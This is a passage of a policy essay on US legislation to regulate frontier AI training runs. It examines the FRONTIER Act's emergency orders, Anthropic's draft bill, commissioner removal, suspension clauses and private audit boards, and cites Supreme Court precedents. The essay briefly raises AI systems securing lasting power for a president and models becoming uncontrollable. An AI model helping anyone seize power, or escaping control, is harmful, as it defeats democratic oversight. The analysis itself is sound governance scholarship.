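The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure of the 2026 bills. The commerce secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view that the danger is imminent. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To continue beyond that, the secretary must issue a final order with a written finding and its factual basis. The final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at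 that time.

A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The judge must set a timetable within ten days of the lawsuit and may cancel an order that is arbitrary or unlawful. Before the final order, courts can review the provisional one only if the developer claims that the law or the secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A president could therefore halt a rival for up to 45 days before any judge asked whether the evidence justified it. A cluster of about 65,000 H100 chips could complete a 10^26 run in that time.

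The secretary could not issue a second provisional order without materially different facts, and must send every emergency order to congressional committees within three days. These rules would expose an obvious abuse fairly quickly but would be less effective against a plausible one, because a judge who isn't an AI expert will hesitate to overrule a technical forecast. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science, and a safety case for a new model is that kind of prediction.

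Under the bill, an order can also apply to "particular persons or categories of persons". This flexibility has good uses, such as letting hospitals keep using a model while the secretary cuts off anonymous customers. But it would also let an administration decide by formal order which companies may use a model, much as the White House reportedly already does by informal request through its vetting system.

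The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only lawful way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a developer's model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If a president phoned a company and told it to stop training for that reason, the company could point to the statute. That protection would not apply if the president cited trade, a contract dispute or a lesser security concern.

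Anthropic's draft gives a rival stronger protection because the department must persuade a judge before it blocks anything, which removes the 45-day gap. This requirement also slows the response to a real emergency, which is part of what the draft's critics dislike.

None of these procedures does much about favouritism. A developer that gets what it wants has no reason to sue, and under the House bill a decision to do nothing requires no written finding. A commission with a consent rule could guard against favouritism better if its statute required findings for approvals as well as refusals and let competitors challenge approvals. *FCC v. Sanders Brothers* (1940), a broadcasting case, is a good precedent. The Supreme Court let an existing radio station appeal against a licence for a new competitor, because Congress had given that right to anyone whose interests the decision harmed. The station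 was defending its own profits, but it could also raise the public interest in its appeal.

Competitors' lawsuits would also carry risks. The leading developer could sue to delay every other company's permit, and a president could encourage a friendly developer to do so. Short deadlines would limit these delays. The court would need to see the safety case, and a rival's lawyers might have to argue about it without showing it to their client.

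Required findings help least when the government trains a model in secret, because there is no finding to review. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government," so the commerce secretary could do little about a lawful military training run, even if the president allowed the secretary to act.

### Making a dismissal costly

If Congress cannot forbid the president from firing commissioners, it can try to make presidents reluctant to do so. The law professors Christopher Walker and Aaron Nielson suggest holding a public hearing after any firing. A dismissed commissioner could describe the applications then before the commission and any pressure from the White House. The president could tell senior aides not to attend, but could not stop the former commissioner, now a private citizen, from discussing matters that were not secret.

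A hearing would be most useful if a commissioner were fired just before a vote on an ally's or rival's run. It might also be the first public sign of an unlicensed run, if a commissioner had been fired for asking about one. Classified facts would have to go to the intelligence committees in private, which would weaken the political effect.

A statute requiring Congress to hold a hearing carries little legal risk, because Congress has long investigated how the executive branch uses the powers it delegates. The requirement would be hard to enforce, though, because each house controls its own proceedings and a majority loyal to the president could ignore it. An opposition majority could hold hearings without the statute, so the Democrats who take control of Congress in January 2027 could start calling dismissed commissioners at once. But a hearing cannot reinstate anyone or cancel a permit,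 and brief bad publicity may not deter a president who expects an AI system to secure lasting power.

A suspension clause would penalize the president more directly for firing a commissioner without cause. After such a firing, the commission would lose its power until the Senate confirmed a replacement, or for a fixed period. Congress would have to specify which power the commission loses, because two versions of the clause would have opposite results.

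If the commission can no longer approve runs but the ban on unlicensed runs stays in force, nobody can start a run. This happens, for example, when a commission under a consent rule loses its quorum. If the permit requirement lapses instead, both rivals and the president's allies may train at any scale. A president who disliked AI regulation could then repeal it in practice by firing one commissioner.

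The lapse leaves every developer free to compete, so it is the better choice for someone who mainly fears an exclusive lead and the worse one for someone who mainly fears an uncontrollable model. Congress could also pass the decision to a court, or back to itself, while the suspension lasts, but none of these options stops the government from training in secret.

Suspension clauses carry more legal risk than voting rules. Supporters would say Congress may withdraw a power it has delegated, and may decide in advance when to do so. They could cite the substitute procedure the Supreme Court applied in *Bowsher*. Opponents would answer that the clause punishes a president for doing what *Slaughter* says the Constitution allows. A judge would also have to decide whether the president had cause, which would restore most of the old protection. If the court struck down the clause but kept the rest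 of the law, the president would hold the full veto.

Congress can get most of the benefit with a neutral trigger that suspends approvals whenever fewer than four confirmed members are in office, whether the others died, resigned or lost their jobs. This high quorum does not require anyone to judge the president's motives, but it would also stop approvals if two members happened to leave in the same month.

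The remaining tool is a president's promise. Sunstein suggests a public commitment, but nobody could enforce it, so its force would depend on what the president said and to whom. A president could easily explain away a vague promise to respect the commission's independence. The Senate could refuse to confirm the first commissioners until the president published a list of causes for removal and agreed to give any accused member written reasons and time to reply. The Senate would lose this bargaining power once it confirmed them.

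Such a promise is lawful because it leaves the president's power intact. Roberts wrote in *Free Enterprise Fund* that a president can always choose to restrain himself in dealing with subordinates but cannot bind his successors.

Archibald Cox's dismissal suggests what a president can lose by breaking a promise not to remove an official. Cox investigated Watergate under a Justice Department regulation that allowed his removal only for "extraordinary improprieties". In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his dismissal anyway. The attorney general resigned rather than carry it out, and public anger soon forced the administration to appoint another special prosecutor. In November a judge ruled the dismissal illegal, but Cox did not return. The promise had made the firing conspicuous, and the new prosecutor pursued the case that helped end Nixon's presidency ten months after the firing.

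That delay would matter more for a compute veto, because a new commissioner could not undo an ally's completed run, whereas a new prosecutor could continue from Cox's files. A promise might make commissioners feel safe enough in their jobs to vote honestly on a favoured applicant's or a rival's application, but it would have no effect on a run that nobody submitted to them.

### A private standards board

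Another approach accepts that the president will control the official who signs the permit and tries to limit that official's choice. Gadinis proposes a private board and outside auditors. Congress could use them in a compute veto by allowing a permit only if an auditor had certified that the safety case met the board's standards. The president could fire the official but not the auditors or board members.

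A board like this can be captured too, either by the companies that pay for it or by the government. The international accounting board that Gadinis takes as his model guards against both. Its members draw their salaries from a foundation they do not control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but not the standards it writes. An AI board could likewise let regulators veto its appointments but not its decisions.

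Washington is considering a weaker version of the idea. Under the FRONTIER Act, private verification organisations would assess the largest developers, but they would need a licence from the under secretary for AI security. The under secretary would have to revoke that licence if, for instance, new technology made an organisation's methods obsolete. Officials might use that rule to retaliate against an organisation that failed an ally of the president. Bot Mutiny reports that under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would only register with the Commerce Department, which gives officials less leverage. However, the companies being evaluated could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

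The main legal limit is an old rule against giving private bodies governmental power. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court let a private organisation help run a telephone subsidy fund because the Federal Communications Commission kept the final decision. A private AI board could therefore write standards and recommend decisions, but a government official would have to be able to overrule it. After *Slaughter*, the president can almost certainly fire that official at will.

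The board would still make both open abuses harder. A rival with a clean audit would have strong evidence that a refusal was arbitrary. The official would have to overrule the auditor to license an ally whose run had failed an audit. The statute could require written reasons for overruling the auditor and publication of the auditor's conclusion, which competitors could use in court. The auditors would probably never see a military run unless Congress required the Defense Department to submit to audits as well.
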